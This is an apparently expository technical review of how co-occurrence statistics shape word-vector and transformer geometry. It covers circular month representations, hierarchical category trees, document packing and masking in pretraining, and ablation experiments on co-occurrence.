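In the Wikipedia data, a month's value with itself doesn't follow the exponential curve, but adding the same amount to every diagonal entry shifts all eigenvalues equally, so their order stays the same. Because M* also has many negative eigenvalues, the theory usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong but gets their relative sizes about right.

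Karkada and colleagues found a similar ring in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, at the last token of prompts like "The month of the year is January". They compared the rings only visually, in side-by-side plots. A ring is weak evidence about its cause, because any similarity measure that depends only on the interval between months produces one, whether the similarity comes from word-pair counts or from something more elaborate that the transformer has learned about calendars.

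### Where the symmetry comes from

Translation symmetry is an assumption about text, but a simple model explains why it should hold. In this model, every seasonal word has a peak time of year, such as winter for "ski", and all seasonal words become less frequent away from their peaks in the same way. Each passage belongs to some time of year, and given that time, its words occur independently of each other. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of two seasonal words then depends only on how far apart their peaks are.

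In this model the months are a small part of a much larger group of words. As with analogies, the eigenvalues grow with the number of words involved, so changing the few entries for pairs of months barely changes the eigenvectors. This is the proposed reason the circle remains when researchers remove those pairs.

Seasonal words also differ in other ways, such as being singular or plural. Karkada and colleagues therefore combined their model with the yes-or-no attributes that explain analogies. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, PMI is the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part. Each eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue then comes from only one of these parts, except for one constant eigenvector. The same word vectors can therefore form a circle of months in some directions and parallelograms in others.

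### Years and maps

Years don't wrap around, so the first year in the set has neighbours on only one side and the matrix is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, assuming an exponential decline and a continuous range of years. The components are still sine and cosine waves with squared amplitudes 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), but the ends of the range now determine the frequencies k, which are no longer whole multiples of one another.

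With σ = 1, the first component completes about 0.65 of a wave between the first year and the last, the second 1.05 and the third 1.56. The first therefore rises through most of the period, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, the first two form an open arch with the oldest years at one end and the most recent at the other. In more dimensions, the arch has ripples, as the circle of months does.

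The researchers found these curves in Wikipedia vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't follow the same pattern as other years equally far apart. These kinks are better evidence than the overall shape because they link a detail of the vectors to a detail of the text. The years have a different irregularity in Gemma 2 2B. Its tokenizer splits a year into separate digits, and years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, get similar hidden states.

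For places, the interval is a distance on a map. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so there is no formula for the waves. Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically for a table in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states. They set the rate of decline by eye and report that the rate has little effect on the patterns. The leading components vary slowly across the map, as they do for word vectors trained on Wikipedia, for Gemma 2 2B and for EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors.

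The analysis of Gemma 2 2B had to leave out the strongest component because it picked out states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, and so reflected the tokenizer instead of geography. The match for the states is also only qualitative, and the similarity tables clearly contain other information about them.

### Reading dates and coordinates with a linear probe

If a word's position appears in its vector as a set of waves, it isn't obvious why a linear probe can recover the position itself. A probe can only multiply each component by a number and add the results. But a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1,

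$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x-\frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2}+\frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3}-\cdots\right)$$

The probe predicts a word's position from the waves in its vector, so its error comes from the waves that are missing. For many evenly spaced words on a loop, the slowest wave leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained, the two slowest leave 24% and the ten slowest leave 6%. In noiseless vectors, a weak wave is as useful as a strong one because the probe can multiply it by a larger number. Strength still matters because vectors with few dimensions keep only the strongest components.

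Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error, assuming that slower waves are always stronger. For positions along a line, the bound on the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. For positions on a map, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving the bound takes about four times as many components. The proof covers positions that wrap around, which makes the task harder because smooth waves must approximate a sudden jump from the end of the scale back to the start.

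The researchers then fitted probes to Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, using 60 randomly chosen years for training and 60 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. Error on the test years rose to a sharp peak at 60 components, where a probe can fit every training year exactly, including the noise. Penalizing large weights removed this peak.

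This affects what one can conclude from a successful probe. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the hidden states of large language models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns published analyses of this kind with static word vectors, which ignore context, in place of the hidden states. The original studies used controls, such as comparisons with keywords, to rule out word associations as the explanation. The static vectors pass these controls too, so the controls can't rule out that explanation.

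The paper also distinguishes two ways language models may do better than static vectors. They may be better at sorting places into the right countries and events into the right centuries, which richer word associations should improve, or at putting the items within each group in the right order. A map or timeline needs both. Liétard and colleagues had earlier found GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities, but Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the comparison used only small models and a few hundred cities.

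The theory also suggests that a linear probe should predict longitude less accurately than latitude when the places span the globe, because only longitude wraps around. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude seems to have a non-linear representation. Tests of whether a circle fits better are still under way.

### How a tree splits

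Categories form a tree rather than a single line or loop. Nava and Wyart take this tree from WordNet, a database that links each noun to the more general nouns above it. In their example, "organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "flower".

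They assume that M* depends only on this distance and falls as the distance grows. On Wikipedia, the average fits the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the distance. The curve gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 at two steps, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four.

The first theorem describes the eigenvectors of M*. One of them has 1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 for the other five words. Each of those five words is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so the two contributions cancel in its row of M*. The row for "flower" gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and the row for "tree" gives −1.80. Multiplying the vector by M* therefore scales it by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue. The vector with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other words has the same eigenvalue.

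The cancellation occurs at every branching point of a symmetric tree, because swapping the two branches below that point leaves all distances unchanged. According to the theorem, one can choose the eigenvectors so that each one either gives all words at the same depth the same value, or contrasts the two branches below a single point and is zero elsewhere.

The second theorem orders the strongest contrasts from broad to fine. In the organism tree, contrasting only the words "plant" and "animal" would give an eigenvalue of 1.80, the same as contrasting "flower" and "tree". But the top split can also include the words below, with "flower" and "tree" on the side of "plant", and "bird" and "fish" on the side of "animal". Words on the same side co-occur more, so including them raises the eigenvalue to 2.71. For the same reason, the leading eigenvalue of a higher split is always at least as large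 as that of a lower one.

| Eigenvector in the organism tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| The other three | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

A model that learns strong directions first would thus separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. The "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" directions both have eigenvalue 1.80, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and a measured component may combine the two.

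### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many small trees taken from WordNet. They counted word pairs in Wikipedia, excluding pairs that spanned two articles. From these counts they calculated word2vec-like vectors with 2,048 entries, the same length as Gemma 2B's. They compared both these vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors with the theory's predictions for trees of depth 3, which have 15 words each. They sampled up to 5,000 trees for each word at the top of a tree.

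Their alignment score compares whole groups of components, because components with equal eigenvalues can mix. It is the fraction of the space spanned by the k strongest measured components that overlaps with the space spanned by the k strongest predicted ones. A score of 1 means the two spaces are identical. Random directions would score k/15 on average, or 0.2 for three components. Summing the excess over chance for every k from 1 to 15 gives a single number per tree, which is 0 for random directions and 7 for a perfect match.

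Both sets of vectors scored well above a baseline in which the researchers shuffled the vectors among all words. They also beat a stricter baseline in which the researchers kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their places in the tree. This second comparison rules out the possibility that any 15 related words would have done as well. With smaller trees of seven words, the number of usable top words rose from 21 to 144, and the score stayed above the stricter baseline for most of them.

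The researchers also took hidden states from the middle layer of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, using only the word itself as the prompt. These scored above the baselines, but the alignment was much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. The researchers didn't search for the best layer or prompt, so the result may understate what the hidden states contain.

### What the proofs take for granted

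The strongest assumption in both papers is exact symmetry, which holds only on average in real text. For dates, the war years break it. For categories, Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence fell with distance even among pairs whose lowest shared category was at the same depth, so it does not fall just because close pairs tend to share a more specific category. They also point out that small irregularities in the table mix components with similar eigenvalues but leave well-separated groups intact.

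The exact formulas also require even spacing, which months and years have but states don't. In a tree, words at the same depth must have the same number of branches below them, which is rarely true of WordNet as a whole. The binary trees in the tests meet this condition because the researchers selected them for it.

A further assumption is that the vectors are long enough to hold every eigenvector of M* with a non-zero eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues used a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so this could require thousands of entries. Shortening the vectors does less damage than one might expect, because it removes the fast waves and fine splits first. For the US states, short word vectors even reproduced the map more accurately than long ones.

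The theories also require each word to have a single meaning. Nava and Wyart filtered their vocabulary to 11,735 word-meaning pairs, and the calendar study excluded "May" from its calculation of the circle from word vectors. Neither theory describes how a transformer's use of context changes the geometry.

### Right angles between parent and child

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) explain category trees differently in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They start from the requirement that moving a hidden state along a concept's direction changes only that concept. Suppose a vector for "animal" has the same positive dot product with the unembedding vector of every animal word, and a dot product of zero with those of all other words. Adding it to a hidden state raises the scores of "dog" and "tiger" equally and doesn't change the scores of "flower"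 and "car". This makes an animal word more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "tiger".

Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "bird" is (1, 1) and "fish" is (1, −1). The difference between "bird" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". Switching from "bird" to "fish" adds (0, −2), so the first number, which represents "animal", stays at 1. If "bird" were (1.5, 1), switching to "fish" would also weaken "animal", lowering the first number from 1.5 to 1. When these directions are at right angles, a model could change the kind of animal without having to correct the broader category afterwards.

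Park and colleagues prove that if such vectors exist, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's must be perpendicular to the parent's. The angle must be measured in coordinates where a concept has the same direction among hidden states as among unembedding vectors. The argument is more general than a theory of co-occurrence because it assumes nothing about word counts and applies to any category within another. It also suggests why the arrangement would be useful. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma and found the predicted pattern. The final version of the paper adds LLaMA-3.

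Nava and Wyart applied the same procedure to vectors calculated from their fitted curve, without a transformer, and found nearly the same right angles. The organism tree shows roughly why. In the simplest version of the procedure, the vector for the concept "animal" is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". Subtracting this average from the vector for "bird" gives a vector at 92.5 degrees to the average, based on the curve's dot products. Wrongly taking "animal" as the parent of "flower" gives an angle of 124 degrees.

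Part of this comes from the averaging. For any group of vectors, the differences between the members and their average add up to zero, so the dot products of those differences with the average also add up to zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Nava and Wyart's controls suggest averaging isn't the whole explanation. They estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of the words below it, and the angles moved away from 90 degrees when they shuffled the vectors among words.

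The co-occurrence result therefore removes the main reason to treat right angles as a sign of a special mechanism for hierarchy. It doesn't refute the proof by Park and colleagues, which only describes what follows if vectors with the required property exist. It also doesn't show that co-occurrence produced the angles in Gemma. The comparison vectors came from a smooth curve over WordNet distances, so the tree was already built into them, and their angles varied more than Gemma's.

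Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second claim goes further than their evidence, because a transformer's training could also favour the same arrangement for its usefulness.

Most of the comparison also concerns the unembedding vectors of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extends the study of hierarchy to intermediate layers and to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. Pair counts for single words don't directly cover such names, and the co-occurrence theory matched Gemma least well in the middle layers. A more direct test would be to train transformers on text in which co-occurrence no longer follows the tree and measure whether the right angles disappear.

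## What a transformer is told about document boundaries

When Nava and Wyart counted word pairs on Wikipedia, they left out pairs that spanned two articles. Standard transformer training has no such rule, so a token can attend to earlier tokens from any document in its training sequence. A special token between documents is often the only sign of where one ends and the next begins. Some developers also block attention between documents.

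### How documents become training sequences

Training runs most efficiently on sequences of equal length, but documents vary widely in length. Freeburg (2026), an independent researcher, mentions a web corpus whose median document has 244 tokens in the preprint *The Announcement Carries the Cue*. If one such document had a sequence of 8,192 tokens to itself, it would fill 3% of it. The rest would be padding, which uses computing time and contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore put many documents into each sequence, which they call packing.

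Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, describe the usual procedure. After the tokenizer has turned the documents into tokens, a program draws documents at random, puts an end-of-document token (EOS) after each one, and cuts the result at a fixed length L:

$$C=d_1\,[\mathrm{EOS}]\,d_2\,[\mathrm{EOS}]\,\dots\,\mathrm{SPLIT}(d_n)$$

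SPLIT shortens the last document so that the sequence C has exactly L tokens.

EOS has its own row in the embedding matrix, like any other token, and the architecture gives it no special role. The model also has to predict it, because EOS is the correct next token at the end of every document. Some developers put a second marker in front of each document. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes both conventions.

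Cutting documents into sequences creates further boundaries that no token marks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes joining all documents into one long stream for the main training run and splitting it into sequences of 16,384 tokens. Where a cut falls inside a document, the next sequence starts in mid-text. To take an extreme case, *Moby-Dick* has 283,267 tokens without its chapter headings, so sequences of 8,192 tokens divide it into 35 fragments, 34 of which start partway through the book. The start of a sequence therefore does not reliably mark the start of a document.

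A long document can also dominate several batches in a row if its pieces stay together. Reflection noticed this from regular dips in the training loss and spikes in the gradients. It now cuts long documents at different random points on each pass through the data and shuffles the pieces before packing. In a later training stage, it keeps documents whole. It discards any that are too long, puts each of the others into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, and accepts some padding.

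### Two probabilities for the same sequence

Suppose document A is a scrap of a recipe, "simmer until thick", and document B is the start of a court judgment, "the plaintiff". If each word is one token, the packed sequence has six tokens: three from A, the marker, and two from B. Under a causal mask, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$P(C)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where x_i is token i. The last factor is the probability of "plaintiff" after "simmer until thick [EOS] the".

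A document mask allows a token to attend only to itself and to earlier tokens of its own document. Zhao and colleagues call this intra-document causal masking. The probability of the sequence then becomes

$$P(C)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P\bigl(x_i\mid \text{all } x_k \text{ with } k<i \text{ and } \mathrm{doc}(k)=\mathrm{doc}(i)\bigr)$$

where doc(i) is the document that contains token i. The last factor is now the probability of "plaintiff" after "the", exactly as if the judgment had been alone in the sequence.

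In the attention formula, this takes one extra condition in the matrix M:

$$M_{ij}=0\ \text{ if } j\le i \text{ and } \mathrm{doc}(i)=\mathrm{doc}(j),\qquad M_{ij}=-\infty\ \text{ otherwise}$$

An attention mask can limit tokens to their own document without also limiting them to earlier tokens. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. One version of its mask has a 1 for two tokens from the same document, whatever their order, and a 0 for any other pair.

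In principle, both masks lead to the same predictions. If a program draws the documents independently, nothing in the recipe helps predict the judgment, so a perfect model with a causal mask would learn to ignore everything before the marker. A model with a document mask doesn't have to learn this.

The first token of each document needs separate treatment. The model predicts "the", the first token of the next document, from the hidden state at the marker. If the marker counts as the end of document A, that state can contain information about the recipe. Reflection leaves the first token of each document out of the training loss, so the model is never trained to make this prediction.

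### How much attention reaches the wrong document

At "plaintiff", the attention weights depend on six scores, one for each token. If all six scores are equal, each token gets a sixth of the weight, so the four tokens in the recipe and the marker get 67% in total. If the model has learned to lower those four scores by 5, each of the four tokens gets e^(−5) = 0.0067 times the weight of a token in B, and together they get 1.3%.

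| Weights at "plaintiff" | Each token of A and the marker | Each token of B | Total on A and the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, equal scores | 16.7% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Causal mask, four scores lowered by 5 | 0.3% | 49.3% | 1.3% |
| Document mask that also excludes the marker | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Only the mask makes attention weights between documents exactly zero, because softmax turns any finite score into a positive weight. If the boundary marker is treated as the end of a document, the mask also hides it from the next document's tokens. If it is treated as the start of the next document, those tokens can attend to it.

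The leak grows with the amount of earlier text. If 2,000 unrelated tokens come before "the plaintiff", lowering their scores by 5 still leaves them with 87% of the attention. Reducing that to 1.3% would require lowering the scores by 11.2. This is mostly a problem near the start of a document, since later tokens have more of their own document to attend to. Even there, a head can put most of its weight on the unrelated tokens and add almost nothing to the hidden state if their value vectors are close to zero.

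### Why resetting positions usually changes nothing

Some developers restart the position count at each document. With rotary encoding, this makes no difference once a document mask is in place. If R_i is the rotation for position i, the score of a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k)=q\cdot R_{j-i}\,k$$

Only the difference between two tokens' positions matters. Counting from zero, "the" and "plaintiff" are at positions 4 and 5. A reset moves them to 0 and 1, but the difference is still 1. The reset changes distances only between tokens in different documents, and the document mask blocks those pairs.

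Resetting position numbers at a document boundary can do harm if there is no document mask. "Thick" is at position 2, three places before "plaintiff". If the reset moves "plaintiff" from position 5 to position 1, the formula treats "thick" as one place after "plaintiff", although the causal mask has never allowed the model to attend to a later token.

Resetting positions at the start of each document changes GPT-2's input even with a document mask, because the input includes a learned vector for each position. A document that starts at position 900 would otherwise get the vectors for 900 onwards. The reset gives it the vectors for 0 onwards, so a token's position measures how far it is from the start of its document.

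Reflection's model, Beam, combines a document mask with a reset. It uses rotary encoding only in layers where attention reaches back at most 512 tokens, and no position encoding in the others. But it also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that depends on the position p itself:

$$\left(1+\frac{p}{2048}\right)^{0.1}$$

For a document that starts at position 14,000, the factor at its first token would be 1.23 without a reset. If p restarts with each document, the factor is 1. The reset therefore has an effect in Beam, although not because of rotary encoding.

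### What "not natively represented" means

No variable in a transformer's architecture holds a document's identity or extent. Each layer works with one vector per token, the positions and the mask. GPT-2 has tables of token and position vectors but no table of vectors marking whether a token belongs to the first or second document in the sequence, though a developer could add one.

This describes only the design of the network. A trained model may still keep track of documents in its hidden states, just as it may keep track of the language of a text or the subject of a sentence, for which the architecture also has no variables.

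A document mask hides the boundaries between documents from the model, which processes each document as if it were the only one. To build the mask, Reflection's training program gives every token a segment number that identifies its document. It uses these numbers to choose which attention scores to set to minus infinity, but they never enter a hidden state. In the example, "plaintiff" gets the same hidden state as it would without the recipe, apart from any effect of its absolute position.

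### The boundary as a learned feature

One can object that documents don't need a native representation. Paragraphs, quotations and chapters have none, and language models learn about them from line breaks, quotation marks and headings. Document boundaries should be easier to learn, because the same token marks every one of them and appears nowhere else.

The architecture allows this, but not in the first layer. There, the query of "plaintiff" and the key of "thick" each depend only on the token itself and its position, so their score is the same whether the token between "thick" and "the" is a marker or a comma. However, the first layer can copy information about the marker into the hidden states of "the" and "plaintiff", which come after it, but not into the state of "thick", which comes before it. From the second layer on, queries and keys can use this difference to lower the score. This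 is harder with many documents in a sequence, because the states must also distinguish a token that follows one marker from a token that follows several.

Freeburg offers some evidence that models use explicit boundary signals. In five models with between 0.6 and 8.2 billion parameters, deleting a structural marker such as a chapter heading made the prose after it harder to predict. Changing the heading's notation made no difference, so the models didn't depend on a particular symbol. Chapter headings are only loosely comparable to document boundaries, since a heading like "Loomings" contains words, unlike EOS, and the text after it continues the same book.

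According to the same preprint, a model that has a reliable signal doesn't need to learn subtler ones. Without a heading, the model has to infer a chapter break from changes in tone and scene spread over thousands of tokens. If this also holds for documents, a model trained with perfect markers might be worse at detecting a boundary when the marker is missing, such as when someone pastes two unrelated texts into one prompt.

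Both sides can agree on the architecture, but they disagree about whether a learned boundary works nearly as well as an exact mask. The answer depends on how well models learn to use the marker during training.

### Recoverable information and used information

In one sense, a hidden state contains every boundary that has a marker. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the hidden state at the last token almost surely identifies the entire input. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a finite context. The components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and the initial parameters must come from a continuous random distribution. After any finite number T of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, it holds with probability one that

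$$s\neq s'\ \Rightarrow\ r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

where s and s′ are two texts, θ_T stands for the trained parameters, and r is the final hidden state at the last token.

In the proof, the squared distance between the two hidden states is a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which randomly chosen parameters miss with probability one. A single setting of the parameters that separates the two texts rules out the first case. If the texts first differ at some earlier token, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token. The last step is to show that training can't move the parameters onto the zero-volume set. This holds because a gradient step may distort the parameter space, but it doesn't map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume.

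Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the closest two hidden states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Someone can still construct collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the theorem doesn't cover models whose parameters have been rounded to fewer digits.

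For the packed sequence, the theorem implies that the state at "plaintiff" would be different if a comma replaced the marker. But changing a comma thousands of tokens earlier would also change that state, and the theorem holds even for an untrained model with random parameters. Such a model can't have learned what a document is, yet its hidden states identify the place of every marker. So recoverability in principle doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on a boundary, or that a linear probe could find it. Recovery can also be hard in practice. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

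The theorem concerns only the tokens in the input, not their source. If a developer joins the recipe and the judgment without a marker, the input is the same as for a single document with those five words, and so are the hidden states. The model can only infer from the content that there were two sources.

With a document mask, the theorem doesn't hold across documents, because its proof requires that the last position can attend to the first token that differs. Replacing the recipe with a poem of the same length doesn't change the state at "plaintiff" at all. The theorem still applies within each document.

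### What unrelated neighbours do to co-occurrence

In the four-word example of "river", "flooded", "savings" and "account", pairs from unrelated documents weakened the clusters without changing the pattern. The following calculation, which is the author's own, extends this to any share ε of such pairs. In them, words i and j meet only by chance, with probability P_iP_j, so the measured probability of the pair is

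$$P'_{ij}=(1-\varepsilon)P_{ij}+\varepsilon P_iP_j$$

If r is the ratio of P_ij to P_iP_j, the PMI changes from log r to

$$\mathrm{PMI}'=\log\bigl(1+(1-\varepsilon)(r-1)\bigr)$$

In the example, r is 1.6 within a cluster and 0.4 across clusters. With ε = 0.2:

| | No unrelated pairs | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI within a cluster | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| PMI across clusters | −0.92 | −0.65 |
| Leading eigenvalue of M* | 2.64 | 2.04 |
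| Time to learn the split | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Every PMI value moves towards zero, but none changes sign, and the pairs keep their order from most to least associated. The largest change is for words that never share a document, whose PMI rises from minus infinity to log ε, or −1.61. The last row, which uses the earlier learning curve with a starting value of 0.0001, shows that a word2vec-like model would find the same division more slowly.

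For word2vec, the share is usually far smaller, in line with the earlier estimate of about one pair in a hundred. If the window covers w tokens on each side and each document has n tokens, with w no larger than n, about (w + 1)/(2n) of the pairs cross a boundary. In 244-token documents, a window of 5 gives 1.2%, and the share reaches 20% only with a window of 97.

In a packed transformer sequence, the causal mask allows each token to attend to all earlier ones. If 8,192 tokens consist of 33 equally long documents, about 97% of the resulting token pairs cross a document boundary. This fraction can't simply replace ε in the formula, because a transformer doesn't weight all pairs equally. It can learn to give little weight to the text before a boundary marker, whereas word2vec can't discount a pair once it has been counted.

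The formula also assumes that neighbouring documents are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues tested packing methods that put similar documents, or documents from the same source, next to each other. The extra pairs would then follow a pattern. If code files always follow code files, for example, words common in code would co-occur more often even when they never appear in the same file.

### What developers report

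OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and used a context window of 2,048 tokens for all its models. Zhao and colleagues took their method of joining documents with EOS from this paper, and they list GPT-3 among the models trained with a plain causal mask. They also cite the paper for the argument that masks tailored to each sequence make training less efficient, and found a 4% slowdown in their own implementation. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, it separated them with one or two line breaks. The model was supposed to use the earlier examples in these prompts, whereas the text before an EOS in randomly packed training sequences was of no use.

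Meta used a document mask when training its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the mask had "limited impact" in standard pre-training but was important in continued training on very long sequences. It gives no figures or explanation for this.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the opposite choice a few months later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of about 4,000. The company packed documents together and did not mask them from one another. When it later fine-tuned the model on example questions and answers, it packed those too but masked them from one another.

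DeepSeek also moved the middle of the text to the end in a tenth of its documents, to teach the model to fill gaps. EOS comes after that moved section, so it marks where a document's tokens stop, which isn't always where the original text ends.

Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, with a document mask on sequences of 4,096 tokens. It followed Zhao and colleagues and gives much the same reason as Meta, that the mask makes long-context training faster and more stable while performance on short texts stays the same. Hugging Face tested its design changes on models of the same size, each trained on 100 billion tokens, before the main run on 11 trillion.

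Reflection trained Beam, which has 501 billion parameters (23 billion active per token), on 23.8 trillion tokens. It used a document mask in the main run and kept the mask when it extended the context to 512,000 tokens. Of the four more recent models, only DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained with attention between documents.

Meta's remark about "limited impact" has at least two possible explanations. The model may learn from the marker to ignore earlier documents, or attention to unrelated text may do little harm. The different result on long sequences is consistent with how softmax works. With sixteen times as much unrelated text, the scores for that text must be about 2.8 lower still to keep its total share of attention equally small. But continued training on long sequences also changes the mix of documents and comes late in a model's development, so sequence length may not be the only cause.

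## Experiments that change which words occur together

In theory, the circle of months comes from how often the names of the months occur near one another. Karkada and colleagues (2026) deleted these co-occurrence counts to test whether they are the circle's only source. If they are, the circle should disappear.

### Months without month pairs

The researchers counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They then set the co-occurrence of each pair of different months, and of each month with itself, to the level expected by chance. This changed 144 of the 625 million entries of M* to zero. They used the edited table to calculate vectors with 1,000 entries.

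The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their vectors even came close to the deleted values.

The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the table and did not change the text. Deleting the sentences would be a harsher test, because it would also remove the other words in them.

In a second test, the researchers kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, and again set the co-occurrence of month pairs to chance level. The ten words were enough to restore the circle. When the researchers used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in the wrong order.

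The researchers identified seasonal words by how closely their vectors lined up with those of particular months, so it is not very surprising that these words reduced the error. Adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly. This result is more informative because it suggests that weak seasonal information is spread through the ordinary vocabulary.

### Why the circle comes back

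The proposed cause is the hidden variable in the earlier model of seasonal words, the time of year, which affects many words at once. In that model, the probability of word i at time t is

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where t_i is the word's peak, and g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\bigl(1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr)$$

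where K(Δ) is the yearly average of g(u)g(u + Δ). The same function K applies to every pair of seasonal words. January's place in the year therefore affects its co-occurrence with "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" just as it affects its co-occurrence with "February".

A calculation made for this report shows what the deletion does. Suppose the 12 months and 1,188 other seasonal words have peaks spread evenly over the year. Let the PMI of two words be the cosine of the angle between their peaks, so it is 1 for words that peak on the same date and −1 for words that peak six months apart. The table of PMI values then has two non-zero eigenvalues, both 600, and their eigenvectors are the yearly sine and cosine waves.

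Setting all month pairs to zero lowers these eigenvalues only to 599.9, but it also creates two new ones of −5.9. The two large eigenvalues still put the months on a circle and give their dot products 98% of the deleted values. The two small ones subtract that 98%, leaving zeros in the full table. Short vectors keep only the directions with large eigenvalues, so they lose this correction and the months still form a circle. Vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros.

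With only ten other seasonal words, the eigenvalues are 8.5 and −3.5. The months still form a circle, but its radius is 64% of the original.

Karkada and colleagues' general argument is that the gaps between the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion stays the same size. Standard theorems limit how far an eigenvector can turn based on the size of the change relative to the gap, so this limit tightens as the number of seasonal words grows. The argument covers a fixed number of leading eigenvectors in a very large vocabulary, and gives no guarantee for later eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues lie close together.

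### Analogies without their word pairs

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had already done a similar experiment on the text itself in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (2020). They studied 26 relations, such as country and capital. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained a matching pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and retrained word2vec from scratch. The main text was 80% of a 3-billion-token web corpus, and the vectors had 300 dimensions.

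Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so in a second version the researchers replaced each deleted sentence with two from the unused 20%, each containing one of the two words. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence with any two words from the relation's list, so that "Lisbon" no longer shared a sentence with "Spain" either. They ran this version with and without replacements. The table gives the percentage of analogies that the vectors completed correctly. BATS is a second set of analogy questions, newer than the Google test.

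| Relation | Full text | Matching pairs deleted | Matching pairs replaced | All pairs deleted | All pairs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, average of 6 | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| BATS, average of 20 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| Name and occupation | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
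| Opposites such as "before" and "after" | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

Most of the analogies still worked, but for some relations it matters that the two words occur together. Accuracy on world capitals fell by about a third. The wrong answers were often close. For the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" and "Valencia" ranked highest and "Madrid" ranked fifth. The vectors still encoded that the answer is a large Spanish city, and the deleted sentences would have helped to pick the right one.

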